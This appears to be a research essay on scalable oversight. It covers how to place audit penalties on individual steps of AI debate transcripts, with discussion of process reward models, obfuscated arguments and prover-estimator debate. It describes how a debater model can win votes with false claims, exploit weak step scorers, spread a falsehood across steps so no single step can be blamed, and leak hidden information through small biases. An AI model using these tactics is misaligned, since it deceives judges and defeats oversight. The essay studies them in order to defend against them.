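These figures are much higher than those for agent transcripts, mostly because the texts are short and the models are newer than those in the mathematics tests. But another model decided whether a critic's description matched the expert's, which adds some error. The clinician's low score also shows that a single human expert can be poor at locating the flaw, though a panel might have done better.

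The last row is the closest to a debate. Bob may correctly say that Alice's solution is wrong but give a false reason, and the verdict then doesn't reveal the flaw in his argument. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and experts missed subtle errors in such arguments. Experts also often disagreed with each other, so some of these flaws may have no agreed description.

### A locator that is right 30% of the time

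A step accuracy of 30% is typical of the 2026 results on hand-built transcripts. Suppose Alice's three turns contain 40 steps of 30 tokens each, and one step is the false claim. When a transcript fails an audit, the developer applies the penalty of 50 only to the step that the locator names. Over many failed transcripts, the false claim receives 30% of the total penalty and the other steps receive 70%. Under a transcript-level penalty, the false claim would receive only 2.5%, so even a poor locator makes its share twelve times larger.

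The penalty is also weaker because the locator misses the claim 70% of the time. At an audit rate of one in 50, the average penalty on the claim falls from 1 to 0.30. Alice gains 0.25 from the judge's votes by making the claim, so her net loss shrinks from 0.75 to 0.05. At 25% accuracy the net loss would be zero, and at the 2025 accuracy of 8.77%, training would favour the claim.

The developer can restore the average by dividing the penalty by the locator's accuracy, which raises it to about 167.

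| Penalty | Share on the claim | Share on innocent steps | Average penalty on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on every step | 2.5% | 97.5% | 1.00 |
| 50 divided equally among the steps | 2.5% | 97.5% | 0.025 |
| 50 on the named step | 30% | 70% | 0.30 |
| 167 on the named step | 30% | 70% | 1.00 |

The larger penalty adds noise, but usually less than the locator removes. The sum of squared penalties, which also measured the noise when a predictor split the penalty, is N × P² for a penalty P on each of N steps. A locator with accuracy a and the raised penalty gives (P / a)². The locator is therefore less noisy whenever

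a > 1 / √N

For a 40-step transcript, the accuracy threshold is about 16%. The 2025 methods were mostly below it, and the 2026 methods are above it. At 30% accuracy, the sum falls from 100,000 to about 27,800. In standard GRPO, the limit on advantages would cancel most of the increase in the penalty.

### Where the wrong blame falls

The calculation assumes that the locator's mistakes are random. If so, an innocent step's chance of being penalized doesn't depend on what Alice wrote there, and by the lemma that applies to "so" and "therefore", the misplaced penalties add noise but average out. If the locator tends to name steps of a certain kind, those steps get a lower reward on average, and further audits only make training more certain to suppress them.

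Suppose Alice makes the false claim in half of her debates, whether she opens with a list of inputs or a walk-through. After a list, the locator's wrong picks are spread evenly, with about a third in turn 1. After a walk-through, two thirds are in turn 1, because line-by-line reasoning gives the locator more to object to. With a penalty of 167, Alice loses about 0.39 more per debate with the walk-through than with the list, which is more than she gains from the false claim. Both openings would score the same under a transcript-level penalty. The locator has reduced the noise but recreated the original problem, because Alice learns to avoid a sound way of arguing.

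The evidence suggests that real mistakes in assigning blame cluster. Xia and colleagues found that wrong blame in Who&When often falls on agents that verify results or retrieve information. These agents tend to act late, when an earlier mistake first becomes visible. They are also among the agents most often at fault, so some of the wrong blame may come from guessing based on how often each agent errs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe the tendency to blame later steps as downstream contamination. For instance, after an early wrong click, an agent may produce a string of error messages and failed retries that look worse than the click.

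In mathematics, whether models place an error too early or too late depends on the kind of error. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models place misunderstandings of the question much too late and errors involving missing or extra quantities slightly too early. They found no clear tendency in either direction for calculation mistakes.

A locator biased toward late steps would pick turn 5 of Alice's debate, where she answers Bob again and restates her conclusion. Training would then discourage her from stating clear conclusions and, if she uses that turn to check her earlier claims, from checking them. A developer can reduce the loss of deterrence by penalizing the named step and everything Alice wrote before it. If the locator's errors were always late, the false claim would always receive the full penalty, and the developer would not need to raise it. But turn 1 would receive the full penalty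 too, which gives up most of the precision the locator was meant to provide.

These studies sort mistakes by agent, position and type of error. None of them compares styles of argument, such as long derivations and concessions, so it is unknown how strongly a locator would favour one style over another. A developer could measure this before training by planting the same false claim in debates written in different styles and counting the innocent steps the locator names in each. Planted errors may differ from those a trained debater learns to make, and the developer would have to repeat the test as Alice's arguments change.

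## Training on labels for each step

A process label is a judgement on one step of an argument rather than on the argument's outcome. With enough process labels, a developer can train a process reward model, which scores every step of an argument. Researchers developed these models mainly for mathematics, and early studies disagreed about how much the labels help beyond checking the final answer. An auditor who marks a false claim also produces a process label, so this research is relevant to how a developer should use the mark.

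### How a process reward model learns

The labels can come from people, sampled continuations or another model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes hand labelling as accurate but costly and hard to scale, so that project and many others use automatic methods.

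*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically instead of relying on people. A model completes a solution eight times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise. On 160 steps that the researchers also labelled by hand, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, because a wrong step then had more chances to lead to a right answer.

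In an earlier variation of the example, 60% of debates that Alice opens with a walk-through go on to contain the false claim, compared with 10% of those she opens with a list of inputs. Soft labels would average 0.4 for the walk-through and 0.9 for the list. The hard label for the walk-through would be 1 about 98% of the time, because eight continuations almost always include an honest one. Hard labels would therefore rarely penalize a style that tends to precede the mistake. Either kind of label would take eight audits per step.

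Another model can also supply the labels. Lightman and colleagues used their largest process reward model to label data for smaller ones. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), GenPRM, a newer type of scorer, writes out its reasons before labeling a step, which also identifies the error.

Training then fits the scores to the labels. Let y_i be 1 if step i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let ŷ_i be the model's estimate of the probability that it is correct. The loss, which training minimizes, is

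−Σ [y_i × log ŷ_i + (1 − y_i) × log(1 − ŷ_i)]

where the sum runs over the labelled steps. If the model gives Alice's false claim a score of 0.9, the claim adds −log 0.1, or 2.30, to the loss. A score of 0.2 adds only 0.22.

### Using the scores to rank or to train

A developer can pick the best of several finished answers by combining each answer's step scores into a single score. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores together, while Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest. Multiplying gives 0.45 for an argument with 40 steps that each score 0.98, and 0.60 for one with ten steps that each score 0.95. It therefore favours the shorter argument, although each of its steps is more doubtful, while taking the lowest score favours the longer one.

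The scores can also serve as rewards in training. Wang, Li and colleagues give the model a reward at the end of each step. In the simplest form of the policy gradient, step i of K then contributes

(ŷ_i + ŷ_(i+1) + … + ŷ_K − b_i) × Σ ∇log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the tokens of step i and b_i is the total score expected from that point on. A developer can instead drop the later scores and credit each step with ŷ_i − b_i, where b_i is now the score expected for that step alone. If Alice's steps score 0.9 on average, a false claim that scores 0.2 gets −0.7 on each of its 30 tokens, and an honest step that scores 0.95 gets +0.05. The false claim would receive this penalty in every debate instead of one in 50, provided the scorer recognizes it. With the later scores included, padding also pays.

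A scorer can rank good answers above bad ones in a fixed pool and still become inaccurate during training, as the model changes to earn higher scores.

### The founding comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems. Annotators compared the model's solutions with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in each, which produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. One scorer was trained on these labels, and another only on whether the final answer was right.

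For reinforcement learning, the model wrote 96 candidates, a program used the scorer or the answer key to help choose one, and the model was trained to imitate it. The outcome-trained scorer chose among complete solutions, while the step-trained scorer chose each step in turn. The second column below shows results for the trained model alone, and the third shows results when a scorer helps choose among 96 answers. The fourth gives the share of correct chosen answers that contained a wrong step.

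| Training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, 96 attempts | Flawed steps behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| The same, then the answer key | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| The same, then the outcome-trained scorer | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| The same, then the step-trained scorer | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Five worked examples, then the answer key | 36.4% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
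| Five worked examples, then an outcome-trained scorer | 31.5% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The step labels did little for the trained model. Training with the step-trained scorer reduced wrong answers by only 0.6 points compared with the answer key, and the outcome-trained scorer did better than both, though the step-trained scorer had far less data. The largest difference in reasoning quality was between models that started from human-written solutions and the model that started from five examples and then trained on the answer key. The figures for flawed steps are also rough. The 3.8% figure ranges from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find an error.

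The outcome-trained scorer worked well partly because it had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In Alice's debate the false claim wins votes, so a scorer trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to rate it highly. The training also had the model imitate good candidates without penalizing bad ones, so the results are weak evidence about audit penalties.

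Lightman and colleagues used models built on GPT-4 and tested their scorers only on ranking solutions. Choosing among many sampled solutions, their process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The process and outcome scorers were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller scorers of both kinds on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled. The scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

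Wang, Li and colleagues ran both tests. In ranking, their step-trained scorer beat an outcome-trained one with all three large models they tried, by 1.7 to 4.1 points on competition problems. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO.

| Model | Problems | Before PPO | Outcome-trained scorer | Step-trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | School | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2 | Competition | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
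| Mistral | School | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral | Competition | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

This is the best early evidence that step scores improve a trained model. But the outcome reward in this comparison came from a learned scorer, which can be wrong. The table therefore doesn't show that step scores beat an exact check of the final answer, which later reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 used in training.

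### Why developers moved to outcome rewards

Outcome rewards need less human input. Uesato and colleagues estimate that a final answer takes one to four tokens per question, while a worked solution takes hundreds. They recommend outcome feedback wherever success can be measured reliably and completely.

Outcome checks can also be harder to fool. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer is opaque and open to exploitation, bringing back problems that exact answer checks had removed. It instead checks each step with a program, which works only where the steps have a formal structure. *PRO-Step* notes that research on process reward models still focuses on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is right. Of the 42 credit assignment methods Zhang read closely, 32 responded in some way to the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps.

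Uesato and colleagues also argue for step feedback because a model rewarded for the final outcome can gain by influencing whoever measures that outcome. If each step's reward depends only on that step, influencing later judgements does not increase the model's reward. Alice would therefore no longer benefit from making statements that leave the judge more receptive in a later turn, but she could still gain by writing steps that fool the scorer.

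*VeriGate* (2026), citing two works from 2025, warns that models trained directly on step scores exploit consistent flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. The results in *Math-Shepherd* show how such a problem can begin. When a 7-billion-parameter scorer ranked answers, accuracy tended to fall as the number of candidates grew, but with a 70-billion-parameter scorer it kept rising. A larger pool gives a weak scorer more chances to overrate a wrong answer.

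Training can have a similar effect. Before PPO, using the step scorer to choose among Mistral's answers solved 37.3% of competition problems, and majority vote solved 35.1%. After PPO, the scorer solved 41.1% and majority vote 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues think the original scorer was no longer strong enough for the improved model. The model may also have learned to exploit the scorer, but they didn't test for that.

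### Correcting only the misplaced credit

A judgement about a step can also change the training signal without being used as a reward. *C³* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the replay method C3, does this for agents that search or shop over several turns. It uses a few fixed rules to flag turns in which the agent issues a malformed action or repeats an earlier query. In one ordinary PPO run, 29% of the tokens in flagged turns had positive advantages, so training reinforced those tokens.

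C³ first lets the training method compute its advantages. For each token in a flagged turn with a positive advantage A, it then substitutes

−κ × q × A

where κ is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the flagged action. The severity q is 1 for a malformed action or an exact repeat and 0.5 for a near repeat. If A is +0.5, κ is 0.8 and q is 1, the token gets −0.4. Negative advantages and all other turns stay as they were.

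The experiments used the same rules in three PPO runs, each training an 8-billion-parameter model on search questions. The first run subtracted a penalty at the end of the transcript, the second subtracted it at the flagged turn, and the third applied C³. Jian and colleagues call the first run outcome-only in their main text, but their appendix describes it as including the penalty at the end.

| Use of the rules | Correct answers, average of seven question sets | Transcripts with repeated queries |
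|---|---|---|
| Penalty at the end of the transcript | 47.8% | 0.159% |
| Penalty at the flagged turn | 47.1% | 0.474% |
| C³ | 50.2% | 0.064% |

Moving the penalty to the flagged turn made repeated queries about three times as common. PPO can still spread a turn's penalty to earlier turns through its estimates of later reward. In the shopping task, success in the run with turn penalties fell from 69.0% to 11.2% late in training because the model's last block of reasoning grew until it used up the response limit. The flagged behaviours stayed fairly stable, so exploitation of the penalty doesn't explain the drop.

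The evidence for C³ is promising but limited. About two thirds of the 2.4-point gain over the first run comes from one of the seven question sets. The spreads Jian and colleagues report come from sampling each trained model's answers four times, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. With GDPO, a relative of GRPO, the gain was only 0.9 points. The rules check only the form of an action, not whether a statement is true.

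*C³* would not work unchanged with rare audits, because it can only reverse existing credit. Without an audit penalty in the reward, Alice's false claim has an advantage of +0.125 when half of her debates contain it. Across 50 debates that contain the claim, one of them audited, the claim gets +0.125 in 49 and at worst −0.125 in the audited one, for a total of at least +6. *C³* applies its rules to every transcript, but an auditor who reads one in 50 needs a penalty far larger than the credit it reverses.

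Two details of C³ could still be useful in audits. First, it changes the advantages after normalization. An audit penalty subtracted at that point would not be subject to GRPO's limit of −2.65, though clipping could weaken it. Second, C³ sets one correction strength for the whole flagged action. When Jian and colleagues set the strength token by token, the score fell from 50.6% to 45.2%, below the 47.6% of the run without C³.

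### Numbered steps

An auditor can mark a step more easily if the debater writes in separate steps. Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob and, to help the judge, asked her to write numbered steps of limited length. They deducted reward when she broke the format. Her accuracy improved more slowly at first than in ordinary training without Bob, peaked lower and then fell faster.

Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format diverted the model's capacity from mathematical reasoning, but they didn't examine the transcripts in detail. The experiment tested the format without labeling or rewarding individual steps, and the judge gave one verdict on the final answer. The result is a reason not to impose short steps on a debater for the auditor's convenience.

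A developer can split the text into steps after the debater has written it, which leaves the debater's style unchanged. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model to split finished science solutions into steps. When the model altered a solution while splitting it, people split that solution instead.

### What an auditor's mark establishes

Once an auditor has found a false claim, marking the sentence that contains it takes little extra work. Lightman and colleagues make the same point about solutions without an answer key, where deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake.

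The auditor should mark the whole claim, including the words that introduce it, because a penalty has little effect on a word to which the model gave a probability near 1, such as "lists" after "the surrounding program removes empty". The words at the start of the sentence were less predictable, so penalizing them has more effect.

Marking one step as flawed doesn't prove that the other steps are true. Experts who labelled every step in *ProJudge* found an average of 6.6 wrong steps per solution, out of an average of about 21. If Alice makes two false claims in a debate and the auditor stops at the first, labelling her other 39 steps as correct would teach a scorer that the second false claim is true. A developer can leave the steps after the first mark out of the loss, as Lightman and colleagues did. The steps before the mark can count as correct only if the auditor checked them in order.

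Labelling rules differ on how to treat steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. Under the instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, labellers can count a step that corrects an earlier mistake as good, and they mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. Labellers following the second rule could mark a true statement about the program surrounding Alice's function as bad, which would discourage the claims that most need an auditor.

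Developers could also use auditors' marks to train a scorer for unaudited debates, but at a failure rate of 5%, 2,000 audits yield only about 100 marks. Lightman and colleagues made each label about 2.6 times as useful by choosing to label wrong solutions that a scorer rated highly. They could identify wrong solutions automatically from the answer key, whereas a developer of debates has to audit a transcript to find out whether it is flawed.

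### Which steps to penalize

A developer who has a mark must decide how widely to apply the penalty. The table compares four rules for an audited debate in which Alice takes 40 steps, the marked claim gets a penalty of 50, and two later steps rely on that claim. As before, the noise is the sum of the squared penalties. The last column gives the average penalty, at an audit rate of one in 50, for a second false claim that the auditor missed.

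| Rule | Steps penalized | Noise | Average penalty on a missed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on every step | 40 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 50 on the marked step | 1 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 50 on the marked step and on the two that rely on it | 3 | 7,500 | 0 |
| 50 on the marked step and 10 on every other step | 40 | 6,400 | 0.20 |

Penalizing only the marked step is the most precise rule. It fully deters the claim if the mark is right, and it doesn't penalize walk-throughs or concessions. But it gives Alice no reason to withdraw the claim in turn 5, where restating it may still win votes. It also doesn't penalize her private reasoning, even if she planned the claim there.

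Penalizing the later steps that rely on the claim gives Alice a reason to withdraw it. Once she has made the claim in turn 3, nothing she says in turn 5 can undo the penalty on that turn. A separate penalty for restating the claim changes what she does next only if another reply would avoid it, so the developer must exempt a withdrawal. The labeling rule that Uesato and colleagues used would penalize the withdrawal too, because it comes after the mistake. The added penalty has drawbacks, since the auditor has to decide which steps rely on the claim, and some of those steps may be valid inferences from a false premise, like the last step of the floor-tile argument.

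Keeping part of the penalty on the whole transcript protects against bad or incomplete marks. A penalty on the marked step alone deters the false claim only if more than a quarter of marks are right. With a penalty of 10 on every other step, that threshold falls to about 6%. When the mark misses the false claim, this smaller penalty reduces the score by 0.20 on average, slightly less than the 0.25 the claim gains from the judge. Raising the smaller penalty above 12.5 would deter the claim even if every mark missed it, and the noise would then be about 8,600.

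The drawback is that some of the penalty again falls on sound text. In the earlier example of Alice's concessions, each failed audit moved the score of "Granted" by about 25. With the mixed rule, each would move it by about 5, so a few failed audits could still make conceding rarer by chance. A style that leads to more failed audits would also still lose reward for its sound steps.

If the auditor reads the whole transcript and can trace what relies on the false claim, penalizing the claim and its restatements is better. If the auditor stops at the first flaw or is often unsure where it lies, the mixed rule is safer.

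## Arguments in which no single step can be blamed

A developer can penalize the flawed step in a debate only if someone can find it. Some false arguments contain a wrong step that nobody can locate. In others, each statement is acceptable alone and the fault is in how the statements fit together. Either kind can fail an audit that checks only the final answer, leaving the developer with no obvious step to penalize.

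### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano had changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of words, but dishonest debaters could still build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

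In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

An argument about prime factors can be false even though the opponent can't identify the false step. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A fast test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate, because it looks so unlike an honest argument. Their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

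A debater can use a general recipe to defend a false claim. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. She then claims both A and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, because if A is true it cannot imply F, and if A is false her first claim is wrong. She can defend each claim with two more in much the same way. Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

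The judge has trouble telling an obfuscated argument from a long honest one. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound and the other says it probably has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments for comparison. The widest disagreement over any claim the judge would have to settle was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

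Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that a debater who cannot identify a flaw loses under classic debate rules, so a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw.

### A penalty of 50 over 100 steps

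Suppose Alice argues in 100 steps that a large program works, and in each step she claims that a different component does its job. One component is faulty. Both debaters know from a failed test that the program doesn't work, but they don't know why. To them, each step is 99% likely to be true, so Bob has no step worth attacking.

If each step had an independent 1% chance of being false, all 100 would hold with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In Alice's argument that probability is zero, because one step is certainly faulty. A judge who considers the steps one at a time sees the same 99% in both cases. Checking ten of Alice's steps at random would find the fault one time in ten.

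An auditor who runs the program learns only that Alice's conclusion is false. The table compares ways of applying the penalty at an audit rate of one in 50, with noise again measured as the sum of the squared penalties.

| Rule | Noise | Average penalty on each step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on every step | 250,000 | 1.00 |
| 50 split evenly, 0.5 on each step | 25 | 0.01 |
| 50 on one step chosen at random | 2,500 | 0.01 |
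| 5,000 on one step chosen at random | 25,000,000 | 1.00 |

The even split penalizes every step, including the 99 that are true, and the penalty is too small to deter anything. If the argument wins Alice 0.25 from the judge and every step is credited with the full gain, each step still comes out about 0.24 ahead, so training reinforces the whole argument. Penalizing one guessed step and raising the penalty to compensate restores the average, but with 100 times the noise of penalizing every step.

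A developer could keep the even split and also add to each step's penalty the penalties of all the steps after it. The first step would then receive the full 50 and the last step 0.5. This discourages Alice from starting the argument, but it again gives large penalties to most of the true steps.

### Faults that lie between steps

Two statements can each be plausible and still contradict one another. For example, Alice might say in turn 1 that only the import module calls the function, then say in turn 5 that the report module calls it with lists that are never empty. An auditor may see that the two statements cannot both be true without knowing which is false. By definition, the decisive error is turn 1, because it is the earliest turn whose correction would remove the contradiction.

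Barnes and Christiano use a different rule for dependent claims, and it points to turn 5. The opponent rates each claim assuming that the same debater's earlier claims are true. Each of Alice's statements might be 50% likely alone, which would suggest a 25% chance that both are true. But if the first is true, the second has a probability of zero.

For training, turn 5 is usually the better place for the penalty. Alice reads turn 1 before writing turn 5, so the model can learn not to contradict it. A penalty on turn 1 would make a possibly true statement rarer even in debates without the contradiction. Splitting the penalty equally, as Shapley values would, would have a smaller effect of the same kind. If turn 1 is the false statement, however, a penalty on turn 5 punishes Alice for telling the truth, so the developer would again have to exempt turns that withdraw an earlier statement.

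Another kind of fault is a word that changes its meaning. Alice might say in turn 1 that the function "handles" every list, which is true in the sense she meant, that it doesn't crash. In turn 5 she might use the same word to mean that it returns the right result. Barnes and Christiano deal with this through cross-examination. The developer saves a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy has no access to later turns, so it can't choose the meaning that best suits them. If the copy from turn 1 answers that "handles" means "doesn't crash", Bob can quote the answer against turn 5, and the auditor can mark turn 5 as the flawed step.

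A missing premise is harder to mark, because the false statement never appears. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models supply one. The researchers took 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter and had a system built on GPT-4.1-mini arrange truthful fragments into posts that suggested each rumour without asserting it. Twelve of the 14 models that read the posts accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim, although none of the posts established the order of the deaths.

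An auditor who marks only false sentences would pass these posts. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when Hu and colleagues had several models vote, or had another model review the models' reasoning alongside the posts. The rumours in the study were unsupported but not necessarily false, so the figures measure how often models draw conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

Barnes and Christiano respond to misleading implications by asking, in each round of debate, which answer the round's claims support better. The honest debater can then attack the implication directly. An auditor could similarly write out the missing premise and check whether the conclusion depends on it. The penalty would then fall on the sentence that draws the conclusion.

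### Prover-estimator debate

These repairs turn a hidden fault into a step that someone can mark, but they don't help with obfuscated arguments, where the wrong step is already explicit and nobody can tell it from the others. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules that don't require Bob to find the wrong step. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely they are.

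1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw at Bob's probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
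4. A random draw picks one combination at those probabilities. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "all subclaims must be true", turns it into a verdict on the claim.
5. If Alice said "too low", she earns the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", nothing. Bob always earns the opposite of what she does.
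6. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judge gives the verdict.

The last round counts in full, and each earlier one counts for a fixed fraction of the round after it.

Consider Alice's 100 steps again. Bob says that the program works with probability 0, and that exactly one component is faulty, with each equally likely. Every random draw then contains one false subclaim, so the verdict always matches his 0. Alice picks a component and says that 99% is too low. If the component works she earns 0.01, and if it is the faulty one she loses 0.99. Since she picks the faulty one once in 100 debates, her average is

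0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Her false answer earns nothing at the start either, because a draw at probability 0 never agrees with it. Bob wins even though he cannot find the flaw in her argument.

#### Stability

The same rules treat some honest arguments badly. If the program does work and Bob gives the same probabilities, an honest Alice earns 0.01 every time. A dishonest Alice also earns 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100, so the training signal separating them is tiny.

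Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly wrong.

An argument from many pieces of evidence does better. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. The supporting studies lose their majority only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. To deny the claim outright, Bob has to doubt the 66 studies by about 26% on average. Alice can pick one he doubts at least that much, and she earns at least about 0.26 when the judge confirms it. Here ρ is about 4.

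With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who knows the answers to her subclaims and argues stably earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. A dishonest Alice earns at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable, provided she faces a suitable Bob who uses moderately more computation than she does. Instability therefore makes the method lose useful answers but doesn't lead it to reward false ones.

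The proof's bound on Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. The 100-way split above is therefore only an illustration, and a real argument would need several levels with a few subclaims each. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, but the current version, from July 2026, corrects this.

#### What the protocol implies for a penalty

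If an auditor copied Bob and gave each of Alice's steps a 1% chance of being the false one, splitting the penalty in proportion to those probabilities would assign 0.5 to each step. When Alice obfuscates in prover-estimator debate, her rewards for individual subclaims average zero and she loses the reward for her answer, which deters her from obfuscating. A developer who followed this example would apply the penalty to the answer, which the auditor knows is false, rather than to individual steps.

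The effect of penalizing Alice's answer depends on where it appears in the text. If she commits to it first, the penalty makes that choice less likely. If she states it after 100 steps, penalizing only the last sentence would teach her to stop before the conclusion but still make the argument leading to it. Private reasoning complicates this further, since she may settle on the answer before she writes anything visible.

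The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) goes further by penalizing fragile arguments directly. It measures the same quantity as stability, under the name fractional block sensitivity. If Bob shows that the sensitivity of Alice's argument exceeds a set limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, weighting his choice by how much the conclusion depends on each one. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 studies support a false conclusion, a random pick among the 66 catches a false claim about a quarter of the time. If she claims 50 of 99, a single error would overturn the majority, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

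This penalty applies to the structure of the whole argument, so nobody has to find a false step before imposing it. A developer could check every debate and use a small penalty, which would avoid the noise of rare audits. But the check requires an agreed rule for how the subclaims combine, which ordinary written arguments seldom supply.

### Barnes's doubt and the replies

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the work for a general audience and says that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had described the original problem, replied in the comments that she admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a little misleading.

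Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why. He suggested that if obfuscation only causes honest arguments to fail, most people who knew about the problem should count the new result as significant progress. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation that way. The original difficulty, she said, was telling good arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could already avoid deception by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. Elsewhere in the discussion, she noted that any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, fails the stability condition.

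Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. He wants more experiments with human participants and thinks later studies of debate were too weak to detect the problem. Barnes acknowledged that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. Her recipe might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with independent lines of evidence.

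Barnes is right about long chains, and Li and colleagues have since strengthened her case. They prove that if every way of arguing for an answer has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that can only query the judge needs on the order of ρ^d queries. A chain of 128 steps, split in two at each of seven levels, has a sensitivity of 2 at each level, so such a protocol needs on the order of 2⁷ = 128 queries and can't do much better than checking every step.

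The protocol also assumes that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. In reply to another reader, Irving said that if Alice were a much stronger or very different model, she could use arguments that Bob can't defend against. If Alice knew which component was faulty, she could always pick a different one for the judge and collect 0.01 each time.

### Whether step penalties would encourage obfuscation

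In theory, penalizing only the steps that someone can identify rewards a debater for making errors hard to identify. In the earlier example, a single false claim lost 0.05 on average when the locator was right 30% of the time. If Alice spreads the falsehood over 100 indistinguishable steps, the locator names each step about 1% of the time. Each step then loses 0.01 on average but still receives the full 0.25 that the argument wins from the judge, for a net gain of 0.24. Alice doesn't have to plan this, since training reinforces whichever versions of her argument earn more.

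Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove a related result for a debate protocol in which Alice reports a probability at each round and Bob can successfully challenge only reports that are off by more than a set tolerance. Alice can bias each report within the tolerance to convey information about a question the debate was not meant to settle. The amount she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while she still wins. They partly address this by checking for a persistent bias over several rounds. By the same reasoning, a step-level audit that overlooks small inaccuracies would allow many of them.

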